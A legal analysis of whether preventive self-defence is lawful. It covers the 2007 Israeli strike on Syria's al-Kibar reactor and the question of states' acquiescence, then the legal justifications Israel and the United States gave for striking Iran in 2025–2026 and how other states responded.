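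Chachko suggests a legal reason for the change. Osirak was a declared reactor that France was helping to build in a distant country, whereas al-Kibar was a secret military project in a hostile neighbouring state. Israel could therefore more plausibly have argued that striking al-Kibar was its last chance to stop a threat to its existence. States might have come to accept preventive force in a case this extreme while still rejecting it for a reactor like Osirak.

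She thinks it would be "unwise to jump to the conclusion" that the silent states had consented, and says only that some "might be willing to entertain" such a right. But she expects scholars and politicians to cite the contrast with 1981, as some already had. Lederman asked what the strike implied for the law in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, on the law blog Opinio Juris. Craig Martin, writing as calls for strikes on Iran grew, replied that advocates of preventive force were treating the lack of condemnation as a sign that states were coming to accept it.

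Chachko also offers explanations that require no change in the law of self-defence. Syria had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty with help from North Korea, a notorious supplier of nuclear technology, so governments may have felt little sympathy for it. They may also have had political reasons to keep quiet.

### The test for silence

Silence that counts as acceptance is called acquiescence. Conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 work on customary law sets out the conditions for it. A "failure to react over time to a practice" may be evidence of *opinio juris*, but only if other states were "in a position to react" and the situation "called for some reaction".

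The Commission explains both conditions in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. To be in a position to react, a state must have known about the practice, or the practice must have been so public that the state can be presumed to have known. The state must also have had enough time and ability to respond. Circumstances generally call for a reaction only if the practice affects the silent state's interests or rights, usually for the worse.

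This rule is cautiously worded. "Over time" means that a government does not accept a practice by failing to protest in the first week, and "may" allows other explanations for its silence. Some still objected that the rule disadvantages states that lack the resources to respond to everything other states do.

Even silence that passes the test is evidence only of *opinio juris*, and a single air raid is not a general practice. At most, the silence after al-Kibar could be an early sign that states were prepared to accept such strikes as lawful.

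### What other governments knew

In the autumn of 2007, most governments did not know what Israel had bombed. Syria reported an intrusion that had done no damage, Israel said nothing, and the foreign press was divided. The two leading theories, according to Ynetnews' *Syrian FM accuses US sources of fabricating news on Israeli raid*, were that the target was weapons bound for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, or a joint Syrian and North Korean nuclear project. A state that did not know Israel had bombed a reactor could hardly have accepted a right to bomb reactors by staying silent.

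Governments knew enough to object to the intrusion itself. Syria had reported foreign aircraft dropping munitions on its territory, and Israel did not deny it. A state that considers any such flight a breach of the UN Charter could have condemned this one without knowing what the target was.

Uncertainty about the target can explain states' silence in the first months after the strike, but not in later years. It became a weaker excuse in April 2008, when the United States publicly identified the site as a nuclear reactor. Syria denied this, and some governments had reason to distrust American intelligence about secret weapons after the invasion of Iraq. The IAEA's 2011 finding that the site was very likely a reactor removed much of that doubt.

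### Whether states had a legal claim to answer

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris) that the circumstances never called for a reaction, because Israel had not claimed a legal right to carry out the strike. He relies on the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice said it had no authority to "ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". A state that claims a new exception to a rule may help change the rule if other states share its view, but it has to make the claim first.

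Unless the attacker claims a right, silent governments cannot know what they are supposed to be accepting. Israel may have believed it was acting in self-defence, but Heller points out that it may instead have known the strike was illegal and gone ahead anyway. A government that kept quiet about a deliberate breach would not have agreed to any new rule.

Other scholars reached a similar conclusion before Israel admitted the strike. Marko Milanovic, answering Lederman, wrote that custom has to form in public and that a covert practice has no effect on the law, even if everybody knows about it. He called the strike's legal implications "nil", at least for the time being. Heller also quoted Tom Ruys, who found that unclear facts, Israel's failure to justify the strike and the lack of reaction from other states largely disqualified it as a precedent.

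Chachko replied to Heller in the comments at Opinio Juris. She noted that conclusion 10(3) refers to a failure to react to a "practice", and that the Commission's commentary does not require the acting state to have stated a legal position, only that the practice affect the silent state's interests. On that reading, either the strike alone or Israel's later admission could have called for a reaction.

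Her reading fits the text better. States do not normally wait for an explanation before they condemn an invasion, and the ban on force protects all of them. If an attacker could prevent other states from acquiescing just by saying nothing, their silence could never be held against them, however many strikes the attacker carried out.

But even on her reading, the silence does not show which rule states accepted. A government that kept quiet because it sincerely thought the strike lawful might have believed that a Syrian attack was imminent, that Israel and Syria were still legally at war, or that any state may destroy a hostile neighbour's secret reactor. Only the last belief would support preventive self-defence. In 1981, by contrast, Blum had told governments exactly which right Israel was claiming.

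### Syria's request for a condemnation

Heller's case is weaker because Syria asked other states to react. Ja'afari warned in his letter of serious consequences if "the international community persists in disregarding these Israeli actions". On 1 October the foreign minister, Walid Moualem, told the General Assembly that the Security Council should condemn the attack, as UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts* reported. He said that failing to do so would encourage Israel to continue. Governments that said nothing after this speech ignored a direct request.

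Syria nevertheless made the request hard to grant. In the same speech, Moualem accused "sources in the United States" of inventing news about the target. A government that condemned Israel for bombing a reactor would therefore have contradicted Syria. If it had accepted Syria's account, it would have been condemning a harmless intrusion that Ja'afari himself had described as "not the first of its kind". Iraq, by contrast, had identified the target of the 1981 strike as a reactor, reported its dead and asked for sanctions.

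Israel and Syria both benefited from secrecy, since Israel wanted to avoid a war and Syria was hiding an undeclared reactor. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, attributes the muted outcry to this secrecy. It finds no appreciable support in either 1981 or 2007 for a new right to stop an enemy from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

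Syria's position, at least, is clear, because it objected to Israel's strike on legal grounds within three days and never accepted that the strike was lawful.

### How complete the silence was

Heller and Chachko assumed that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had said nothing about the strike. Heller thought the Movement had stayed silent because silence was "legally costless" when Israel had claimed no right, and he pointed out that it had rejected preventive force as recently as 2005. In a comment under Heller's post, the Australian scholar Andrew Garwood-Gowers corrected them, noting that the Movement had condemned the strike at its 2012 summit.

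The Non-Aligned Movement had condemned the strike three years earlier. At a summit in Sharm el-Sheikh on 16 July 2009, its leaders declared that the attack on "a Syrian facility" in September 2007 "constitutes a flagrant violation of the United Nations Charter". Egypt's ambassador sent the passage to the Security Council that September, before a meeting of heads of state on nuclear weapons, and asked for it to be circulated as a Council document (Abdelaziz, 2009, *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative*). The Movement repeated the condemnation almost word for word at its next summit (Non-Aligned Movement, 2012).

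This was a legal judgement, and the Movement made it after the United States had published its evidence. In 2012 its leaders condemned the strike on Syria under the general ban on force, without claiming that the site was peaceful. A separate paragraph called attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a grave violation of international law. Their objection to the strike therefore did not depend on whether Syria had been building a reactor.

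The condemnation also has weaknesses as evidence. It was one sentence in a very long document that the members adopted together, and they may have included it out of solidarity with Syria without much thought about self-defence. They did not mention imminence or answer any argument for the strike. Arab governments that had been silent in 2007 may have been no more indignant in 2009. Still, a government that publicly joins others in calling a strike illegal cannot reasonably be said to have accepted it by keeping quiet.

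Lawyers have overlooked protests before. In *'Targeted killing' and the lack of acquiescence*, Schweiger (2019) tested the common claim that governments had silently accepted targeted killing, the practice of killing selected individuals, often by drone. She examined more than 900 debates in the Security Council and the UN Human Rights Council and found that most states had condemned Israel's targeted killings. They had also raised concerns about armed drones, but had not protested directly against American strikes.

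Schweiger's results suggest two checks on any claim of silence: searching the UN's records, including statements by groups of states, before assuming that nobody objected, and considering who the attacker was. A government may avoid criticising the United States by name because it depends on American aid or protection, and such caution is weak evidence of its view of the law. Schweiger concludes that even where states really were silent about American drone strikes, their silence does not amount to a legal position.

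The Security Council never debated the al-Kibar strike, so unlike with targeted killing, there is no neglected Council debate to find. The states that remained silent were mostly outside the Non-Aligned Movement. Britain and France, for example, both voted to condemn Israel over Osirak in 1981 but are not known to have condemned it over al-Kibar. This silence is the best evidence of growing tolerance for such strikes, but it involves far fewer states than the early accounts implied.

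### Israel's acknowledgement in 2018

Israel officially admitted the strike in March 2018, when the military censor lifted its restrictions. Israeli media published interviews with pilots and former leaders, including Ehud Olmert, the prime minister in 2007. The interviewees described how Israel discovered the reactor and how officials argued over what to do, then waited to see whether Syria would retaliate. Gadi Eisenkot, the head of the armed forces, said the message of the 2007 strike, like that of the 1981 strike, was that Israel would not accept a capability that threatened its existence.

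The interviews showed that Israel had kept quiet for so long because its leaders wanted Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to be able to deny that he had lost a reactor, so that he would not feel compelled to retaliate. This undercuts an earlier suggestion by Christine Gray, a leading authority on the law on the use of force, that Israel's silence might mean it did not find preventive self-defence a plausible justification. The interviews did not reveal what legal justification Israel would have given. The only reference Chachko found to a lawyer's part in the decision was that the attorney general, Meni Mazuz, had helped to draft the government's authorisation.

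After Israel's admission, no government could say it was unsure who had bombed al-Kibar. Milanovic and Ruys had relied partly on the unclear facts, and that part of their argument no longer holds. But Israel still had not claimed a legal right. Eisenkot was describing a policy, and in the Nicaragua case the International Court had treated similar American explanations as "statements of international policy", which did not assert any rule of law. Heller concluded that the admission had "no legal implications whatsoever". Chachko thought it might have called for a reaction, and she urged Israel to publish its legal position if it had one.

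She also observed that Israel's admission brought no new wave of condemnation. This second silence is even weaker evidence of consent than the first, because more than ten years had passed and the Non-Aligned Movement had already condemned the strike twice. Assad's forces had spent much of that time attacking Syrian civilians, which made his government's sovereign rights an unattractive cause to defend. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, had also controlled the area around al-Kibar for a time, so many governments were probably glad that no reactor was there. As with Osirak, that relief doesn't show that they considered the strike lawful.

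Milanovic allowed that later events could change the strike's meaning, because new custom often begins as a breach of the old. For that to happen, a state would have to openly claim the right that Israel did not assert in 2007, and other governments would have to accept the claim.

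## How Israel and the United States justified striking Iran

Israel never gave a legal reason for destroying the Syrian reactor in 2007. When it attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, it sent the Security Council a legal justification within four days. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and wrote to the Council five days later. Both governments wrote again in March 2026, after starting a second war against Iran together. Unlike in 2007, other states had legal claims to accept or reject, although those claims changed between the two wars.

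### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Israel began its attack the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel's *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a working paper for the Conference on Disarmament, lists the main targets, including the enrichment complex at Natanz, which held about 19,000 centrifuges, the uranium conversion and centrifuge plants at Isfahan, and the Arak reactor with its heavy-water plant. Israel also bombed laboratories, missile factories and the headquarters of SPND, a defence ministry organisation that Israel accused of weapons research. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, Israel also targeted the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, reportedly without effect.

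On 22 June, American bombers and submarines attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The bombers carried munitions that Israel did not have, designed to reach underground halls. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. President Trump announced strikes on Iran's leaders and on its missile and nuclear programmes, according to Carnegie's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026). Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The strikes again hit Natanz, among other nuclear sites. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), told the UN that attacks on 27 March struck the heavy-water plant near Arak and a uranium-processing site at Ardakan, and that other attacks had landed near the working power station at Bushehr.

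The April ceasefire did not hold completely. In June, American forces struck targets on Iran's coast after an attack on a commercial ship, and the two sides then agreed again to halt attacks (D'Urso, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*, 2026). By August, the main nuclear sites were badly damaged, but experts warned that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

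### The letters to the Security Council

Israel's first letter, from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar through UN ambassador Danny Danon, described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons" (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*). It did not mention Article 51, which fits Israel's later argument that it was already at war with Iran and needed no new claim of self-defence. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) takes Israel's failure to notify the Security Council immediately after its first strikes as a sign that Israel knew it was not responding to an armed attack. That reads too much into a four-day delay, since the United States took five days to notify the Council and explicitly invoked Article 51.

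The United States invoked Article 51 in the first sentence of its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (U.S. Mission to the UN, 2025), saying it had acted in collective self-defence and had "advanced vital United States interests in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (U.S. Mission to the UN, 2026) described the new war as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict". Sa'ar wrote for Israel on the same day, and *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) quotes his letter at length.

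All four letters cite past Iranian attacks, attacks by armed groups that Iran supports, and the failure of diplomacy. They differ on three other claims.

| Claim | Israel, June 2025 | United States, June 2025 | United States, March 2026 | Israel, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imminent attack | Yes | No | Only how to judge imminence | Delay would soon make defence impossible |
| Collective self-defence of Israel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
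| A war already in progress | In passing | Yes, between Israel and Iran | Yes, involving the United States too | Yes |

State Department Legal Adviser Reed Rubinstein published the fullest American defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on 21 April, six weeks after the second letter.

### Iran's earlier attacks

Self-defence does not allow punishment for an attack that is over, so a government that cites past attacks has to connect them to a present danger.

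Israel cited recent Iranian attacks. *Operation “Rising Lion”*, a legal paper by the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs reprinted in the journal *JUSTICE* (2026), lists about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024, and about 200 more ballistic missiles that October. Rubinstein's list for the United States goes back further. It includes the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the bombing that killed 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983, roadside bombs that killed at least 600 Americans in Iraq, and more than 100 attacks on American forces in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024.

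A government can reasonably argue that a series of attacks should be judged together. Otherwise an enemy could fire missiles every few months and be safe from a response each time it paused. Rubinstein quoted William Taft, an earlier Legal Adviser, who wrote in 2004 that whether a response is proportionate depends partly on whether the latest attack was one of a series and on how much force would deter further attacks. Israel also had reason to expect another attack. According to its foreign ministry, a senior Iranian general promised in February 2025 to repeat the attacks of 2024 "at the right time".

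Israel struck more than eight months after Iran's last direct attack, for which it had already retaliated. *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, published in the American law journal Just Security, adds that both Iranian barrages followed Israeli attacks. Israel killed Iranian officials in a government building in Damascus in April 2024, before the first barrage, and a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon before the second, in October. The enrichment plants played no part in the missile attacks, so destroying them would not have prevented another such barrage.

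The older American grievances add little to the legal case for the strikes. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, published by Just Security, points out that the United States settled the hostage crisis with Iran in 1981 and did not rely on that crisis to justify fighting Iranian forces in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The recent record offers even less support, since Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the June 2025 ceasefire and 28 February 2026. The American letter of 10 March also cited "ongoing" Iranian missile and drone attacks, but those attacks were retaliation for the new war and cannot justify starting it.

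### Attacks by armed groups

Both governments also held Iran responsible for attacks by Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq and Syria. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court accepted a rule from the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, under which a state commits an armed attack if it sends an armed group to carry out attacks as grave as those of a regular army, or has "substantial involvement" in them. The Court held that giving a group weapons or logistical support is not enough.

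Danon and Sa'ar used the language of this rule when they told the Council that Iran was "substantially involved" in the groups' attacks. Israel's foreign ministry later argued that such involvement "legally constitutes an armed attack by Iran". It cited Iranian money, weapons, training, intelligence and guidance as evidence. It also noted that Iran's ambassador to Lebanon was reportedly hurt in September 2024 when his pager exploded along with others belonging to Hezbollah. The ministry added that Hamas and Hezbollah officials had acknowledged Iran's part in planning large invasions of Israel. Rubinstein went further, saying the United States had established that Iran directed, controlled and even actively participated in some operations.

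If Iran planned and directed particular attacks, it would be hard to treat it as only a supplier. The evidence that it did so is probably strongest for Hezbollah. A defence of Israel on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites the American scholar Geoffrey Corn's view that Iran's control over Hezbollah met the test in *Tadić*, a 1999 judgment of the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia. Under that test, a state must have "overall control" of a group, including a part in planning its operations. But the tribunal used the test to decide whether a conflict was international, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to use it to decide whether a state is responsible for a group's acts.

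In their letters, neither government linked specific attacks to specific Iranian involvement. Israel's foreign ministry acknowledged that Iran's degree of control over each group "has fluctuated over time" and said that a full account was beyond the scope of its paper. This makes it difficult to check whether Iran did more than arm and fund the groups in any given case.

Attributing the militias' attacks to Iran would also not settle whether bombing Natanz was necessary. Xu objects that Israel struck nuclear and military sites deep inside Iran rather than trying to stop a particular militia attack. Israel and Hezbollah had agreed to a ceasefire in November 2024. The Houthis were still firing at Israel in June 2025, but those attacks did not involve Iran's centrifuges.

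### Imminence as the last chance to act

Israel's main claim in June 2025 was that a nuclear threat had become imminent. Iran had no nuclear weapon to use, so Israel was relying on a wider reading of "imminent", under which a threat qualifies if the defender is about to lose its last workable chance to stop it.

The usual authority is a set of principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. He held that imminence depends on all the circumstances, and *JUSTICE* quotes the five that he named:

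- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity"
- the likely scale of the attack and of the harm if nobody prevented it
- the likelihood of other opportunities for effective self-defence that would cause less serious collateral harm

Time is only part of this test. Suppose a government knows that plotters will bomb one of its cities on an unknown date, and that they will meet once and then scatter. It may have to act at the meeting, even if the bombing is weeks away. Bethlehem held that a state does not need to know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take.

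Applied to Iran, the argument is that a nuclear attack could destroy much of a small country, that Iran had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction and had fired missiles at it, and that Israel could not safely attack once Iran had a bomb. Rubinstein put this most directly, writing in a footnote that the "last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. He also cited Bethlehem. Zipperstein and Tucker, writing in *JUSTICE*, defend anticipatory self-defence as an alternative justification for the 2025 operation, though they prefer to argue that the war had already begun.

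Israel supported the claim with evidence of an accelerating programme. It said in its working paper that Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and could produce weapons-grade material within days. It also said that experts at SPND were working on neutron initiators, which start a weapon's chain reaction, and on systems for detonating explosives at many points at once. Israel said Iran planned to have 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. American intelligence agencies agreed early in 2025 that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium within days, but they thought it had not decided to build a weapon and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

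That missing decision is the main difficulty. Bethlehem wrote about armed groups that are typically already carrying out attacks, and the closing of an opportunity is only one of his factors. Michael Schmitt, an American military law scholar, led the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare. Most of them accepted that a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", but only against an attacker clearly committed to launching an armed attack. Iran's threats and its 2024 missile attacks are evidence of hostility, but they do not show that Iran had committed itself to a nuclear attack on a country widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

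Israel can answer that no intelligence service could be sure of learning about such a decision in time, and that a mistake could be fatal. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it would apply to almost any hostile state with an advanced nuclear programme, so it leaves the word "imminent" with very little meaning.

The reasons for the timing are also mixed. Israel's foreign ministry said that Israel had weakened the groups around it and destroyed Iranian air defences, that the Assad government in Syria had fallen, and that Iran was trying to rebuild what it had lost. Israel had limited time to act partly because Iran would soon be harder to bomb. That bears on whether Israel would have another chance to act, but not on whether Iran was going to attack.

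Israel made a similar claim in March 2026. According to Meletis, Sa'ar told the Council that Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon have reached a stage at which effective defence was impossible. Less than nine months earlier, Israel had described its first campaign as the last window, and in September 2025 it had said that it had neutralised the imminent threat. These earlier statements are compatible with the 2026 claim if Iran used the time gained by the first campaign to rebuild. But together they show how a state can repeatedly find a last chance to act while its enemy keeps trying to develop the capabilities it fears.

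The evidence for an imminent threat was also weaker in 2026. Just Security notes that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had acknowledged shortly before the attack that Iran was not enriching uranium, though he said it was working towards being able to. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation". In its letter of 10 March, the United States asked the Council to judge imminence in light of Iran's conduct over decades. By April, Rubinstein had dropped this argument, writing that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

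### Collective self-defence of Israel

A state may use force to defend another state that has suffered an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help. The helping state has no wider right to use force than the victim, so the American justification in 2025 depended largely on Israel's.

When American bombers struck on 22 June, Iran was firing missiles at Israeli cities, killing 28 civilians over the twelve days of fighting, according to Israel's foreign ministry. The United States was helping an ally under fire that week, but Iran was responding to Israel's attack of 13 June. A state that starts a war illegally cannot claim self-defence when its victim hits back. Even if Iran's strikes on civilians broke the laws of war, they did not give Israel a right of self-defence that it had lacked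 on 13 June.

The choice of targets is a further problem for the American justification. The United States told the Council that it had aimed "solely against the Iranian nuclear programme", but bombing enrichment plants did not stop the missiles then falling on Israel. Even if the United States had a right to defend Israel from those missiles, that right would not obviously cover bombing Fordow. The United States therefore needed Israel's claim about a future nuclear attack, but it did not describe that attack as imminent in its letter.

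The United States also did not mention an Israeli request in either letter, though it wrote of "close coordination" with Israel in 2025 and "close cooperation" in 2026. Rubinstein stated in April 2026 that the United States was fighting at Israel's request, which Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) treated as news. He added that the United States had explained this in its letters, including the one of 10 March, but that letter contains no such statement. Israel had openly urged the United States to join the 2025 campaign, so the lack of a recorded request is probably a minor defect in the US justification. It is a much smaller defect than the absence of an Iranian attack in progress on 28 February 2026.

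### A war already in progress

The continuing-conflict argument does not require an imminent threat, because once two states are at war, each may attack the other's military objectives even if they pose no immediate danger. An essay published on Lawfare, an American legal site, gives the example of a tank far behind the front line. The enemy may destroy it because it could fight later, even though it threatens nobody at that moment.

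Supporters of this argument say Israel and Iran were at war by April 2024, when Iran fired missiles directly at Israel, or earlier if attacks by armed groups count. They argue that the war did not end when the firing paused, and that sites contributing to a nuclear weapon are military objectives. On this view, Israel could lawfully bomb those sites in June 2025 as part of the existing war, without showing that a nuclear attack was close.

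Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli scholars, made this case on Just Security on 15 June 2025. They found the framework more convincing than either anticipatory or preventive self-defence, and said that Israel had not yet offered a clear legal argument. Two days later, Danon and Sa'ar mentioned an "ongoing armed conflict", but only when describing how Israel was fighting, so they may have meant the war since 13 June. Gilad Noam, Israel's deputy attorney-general, was clearer that month. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that Israel had launched the operation "as part of the ongoing armed conflict". By August the foreign ministry had made this its main argument and imminence its secondary one. Zipperstein and Tucker also support it in *JUSTICE*, arguing that Israel was under "no time deadline" to defend itself.

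The argument has a moderate and an extreme version. In the moderate version, Cohen and Shany still require the use of force to be necessary and proportionate. Israel's foreign ministry considers that assessment "unnecessary in the first place", though it maintains that Israel would meet both requirements. Rubinstein agrees that a state need not reapply necessity and proportionality during a war. The best-known extreme version is that of the late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who held that a state fighting in self-defence may continue "until the enemy is utterly crushed". He defended the Osirak raid on the ground that Iraq and Israel were still at war.

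For the 2026 war, the argument also requires that the June 2025 ceasefire did not end the conflict. Rubinstein relied on a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which a conflict ends when military operations have generally ended and the parties are unlikely to resume them. He argued that Iran, Israel and the United States had made no peace agreement and had all kept planning for more fighting. The Israeli military's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) took the same position, describing the attack as "not the initiation of a new armed conflict".

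This argument has some merit. States at war do not report to the Security Council before each battle, and a short truce does not require a defender to wait for another attack. Iran and Israel had also exchanged fire repeatedly in 2024, whereas Iraq and Israel were not fighting in 1981.

The argument, however, uses the Red Cross test to decide whether a state may attack, which is a question for a separate body of law. The test determines when the laws of war protect people, and it sets a low threshold for a conflict to begin and a high one for it to end so that prisoners and civilians do not lose that protection. Just Security notes that the capture of a single soldier may be enough to begin a conflict. If the test also governed the right to attack, one border arrest could justify a bombing campaign years later. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not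 make Russia's full invasion in 2022 lawful.

The statement Rubinstein cited to justify dropping necessity and proportionality does not support him. He quoted Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser in 2016, as saying that a state need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each action against an armed group. Egan was discussing a state that had already "lawfully resorted to force", and he mentioned only imminence. In the same year, the US government said that necessity and proportionality still limit self-defence during an armed conflict when force could affect other states' rights.

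Schmitt takes a position between the two camps, in a passage that Xu quotes. A right of self-defence continues if the fighting has been "relatively uninterrupted", but a state should reassess its case when the conflict changes significantly, as it did when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites "following a relative lull". This seems the most workable rule, because a state doesn't have to justify every raid separately but can't rely on an old exchange of missiles indefinitely.

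The American version of the continuing-conflict argument is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier statements. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities after June 2025, but Trump had announced an "Official END" to that war, and in October 2025 the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. On Rubinstein's reasoning, the United States would also be able to bomb Iran again without a new justification as long as there was no settlement. In November 2026, Trump said that a deal to end the war was unnecessary, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

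### Whether diplomacy had run out

All four letters include the claim that peaceful means had failed, which necessity requires. This claim also answers the objection that the United States itself made to the Osirak raid in 1981, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

The United States and Iran had been negotiating since April 2025, with Oman mediating. The Americans told the Security Council that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith or to stop enriching uranium beyond civilian needs. Israel could also cite the IAEA Board's finding of 12 June. After the 2026 war began, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, reminded the Council that it had demanded a halt to Iranian enrichment in several resolutions since 2006, L'Orient Today reported. Those resolutions imposed sanctions and did not authorise force, but they show that Iran had resisted peaceful pressure for many years.

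In both wars, however, the attack came while talks were under way. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after Israel struck in June 2025. Shortly before the February 2026 attack, Omani mediators said that technical discussions would continue the following week. Just Security adds that an earlier agreement had limited Iran's nuclear programme under inspection until Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Two surprise attacks between scheduled meetings are poor evidence that no alternatives remained, although a government may honestly conclude that talks are hopeless before they formally end.

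The failure of talks would not by itself have justified the strikes, because Iran's refusal to accept American terms on enrichment was not an attack. A state has a right of self-defence only if an attack has occurred or is imminent, and the requirement of necessity then limits that right.

### The claim that neither government made

Neither Israel nor the United States openly relied on preventive self-defence. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the 2025 operation a "preemptive strike", but Schmitt, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, was unsure whether Katz meant it as a legal term. Israel's foreign ministry wrote that the operation "was not an act of 'preventive self-defense'". The United States had reason to avoid the doctrine because, according to Just Security, it had taken the view after Osirak that another state's military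 capacity "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for using force.

Much of what the two governments wrote would still fit a claim of preventive self-defence. Israel said it had acted to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States said it had meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. Rubinstein came closest to making such a claim in his footnote, because a right to strike before a hostile state has a bomb is hard to distinguish from preventive self-defence. But he offered that right as background to his case, which rested on an existing war.

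In 1981, Blum asked the Security Council to accept a wider right of self-defence, and all fifteen members voted against Israel. To justify striking Iran, Israel and the United States instead argued that Iran's conduct made their strikes lawful under the existing rules. They offered so many grounds that a government could support the strikes without accepting any right to attack a nuclear programme early.

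## How states, the Security Council and scholars judged the strikes on Iran

Few other governments discussed the legal reasons Israel and the United States gave for striking Iran. Some called the strikes unlawful, some regretted them without judging their legality, a few endorsed them, and many made no statement of their own. The Security Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes or the attack that began the 2026 war, but in March 2026 it condemned Iran for attacking its neighbours.

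### Reactions in June 2025

The Security Council met within hours of Israel's first raids on 13 June. According to the United Nations' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*, Russia condemned a "military adventure", and Pakistan called the attacks "all the more morally repugnant" because Iran and the United States were negotiating. Algeria's ambassador rejected Israel's reasoning, saying that "the only thing that pre-emptive action could prevent is peace." Kuwait, speaking for the six Gulf monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), condemned the attacks regardless of their justification.

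Groups of states soon condemned Israel's attack in legal terms. *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a petition by legal scholars on Völkerrechtsblog, quotes three of them. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, with 57 members, called the attack a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia, called it a gross violation of the Charter and international law. The Non-Aligned Movement, with 120 members, condemned an "unprovoked" attack and the deliberate targeting of peaceful nuclear facilities.

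The Non-Aligned Movement had taken almost two years to condemn the al-Kibar strike, but its coordinating bureau condemned the attack on Iran the same day, so nobody could mistake its members' position for consent. However, most of the 120 member governments cannot have debated the statement before the bureau issued it. The three groups' memberships also overlap, and not every member agreed. India, which belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, said it had taken no part in the discussions on that group's statement.

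Western members of the Council mostly avoided the legal question. France said Iran's nuclear programme had no credible civilian justification, and Denmark said Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon. Greece came closest to supporting Israel, saying Israel had a right to defend itself but that only diplomacy could bring lasting security. Slovenia shared the worries about Iran but called strikes on civilian nuclear infrastructure "unacceptable", wherever they happened.

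The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, affirmed on 16 June that Israel had a right to defend itself, but did not say whether Israel was exercising that right when it attacked Iran. Galbraith (2025) notes in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* that the statement also called for a diplomatic solution and that President Trump hesitated before signing it, six days before he bombed Iran.

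According to Galbraith's count in the *American Journal of International Law*, six states besides Iran doubted or denied the legality of the American strikes at the Council's 22 June meeting: Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone. Only Israel clearly supported the strikes.

The six did not all rely on the same rule. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'* records that Pakistan objected to attacks on sites under IAEA safeguards, while Algeria repeated the sentence from the Agency's Resolution 444 about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Sierra Leone objected that the United States had neither the Council's authorisation nor a clear claim of self-defence against an imminent attack. This implies that an imminent attack can justify force, a position Sierra Leone's delegate also took after Osirak.

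The Gulf monarchies condemned Israel, but nine days later, when the United States was the attacker, they asked only for maximum restraint and an end to the fighting. Several of them host American bases, so their caution probably reflects dependence on Washington more than a different view of the law.

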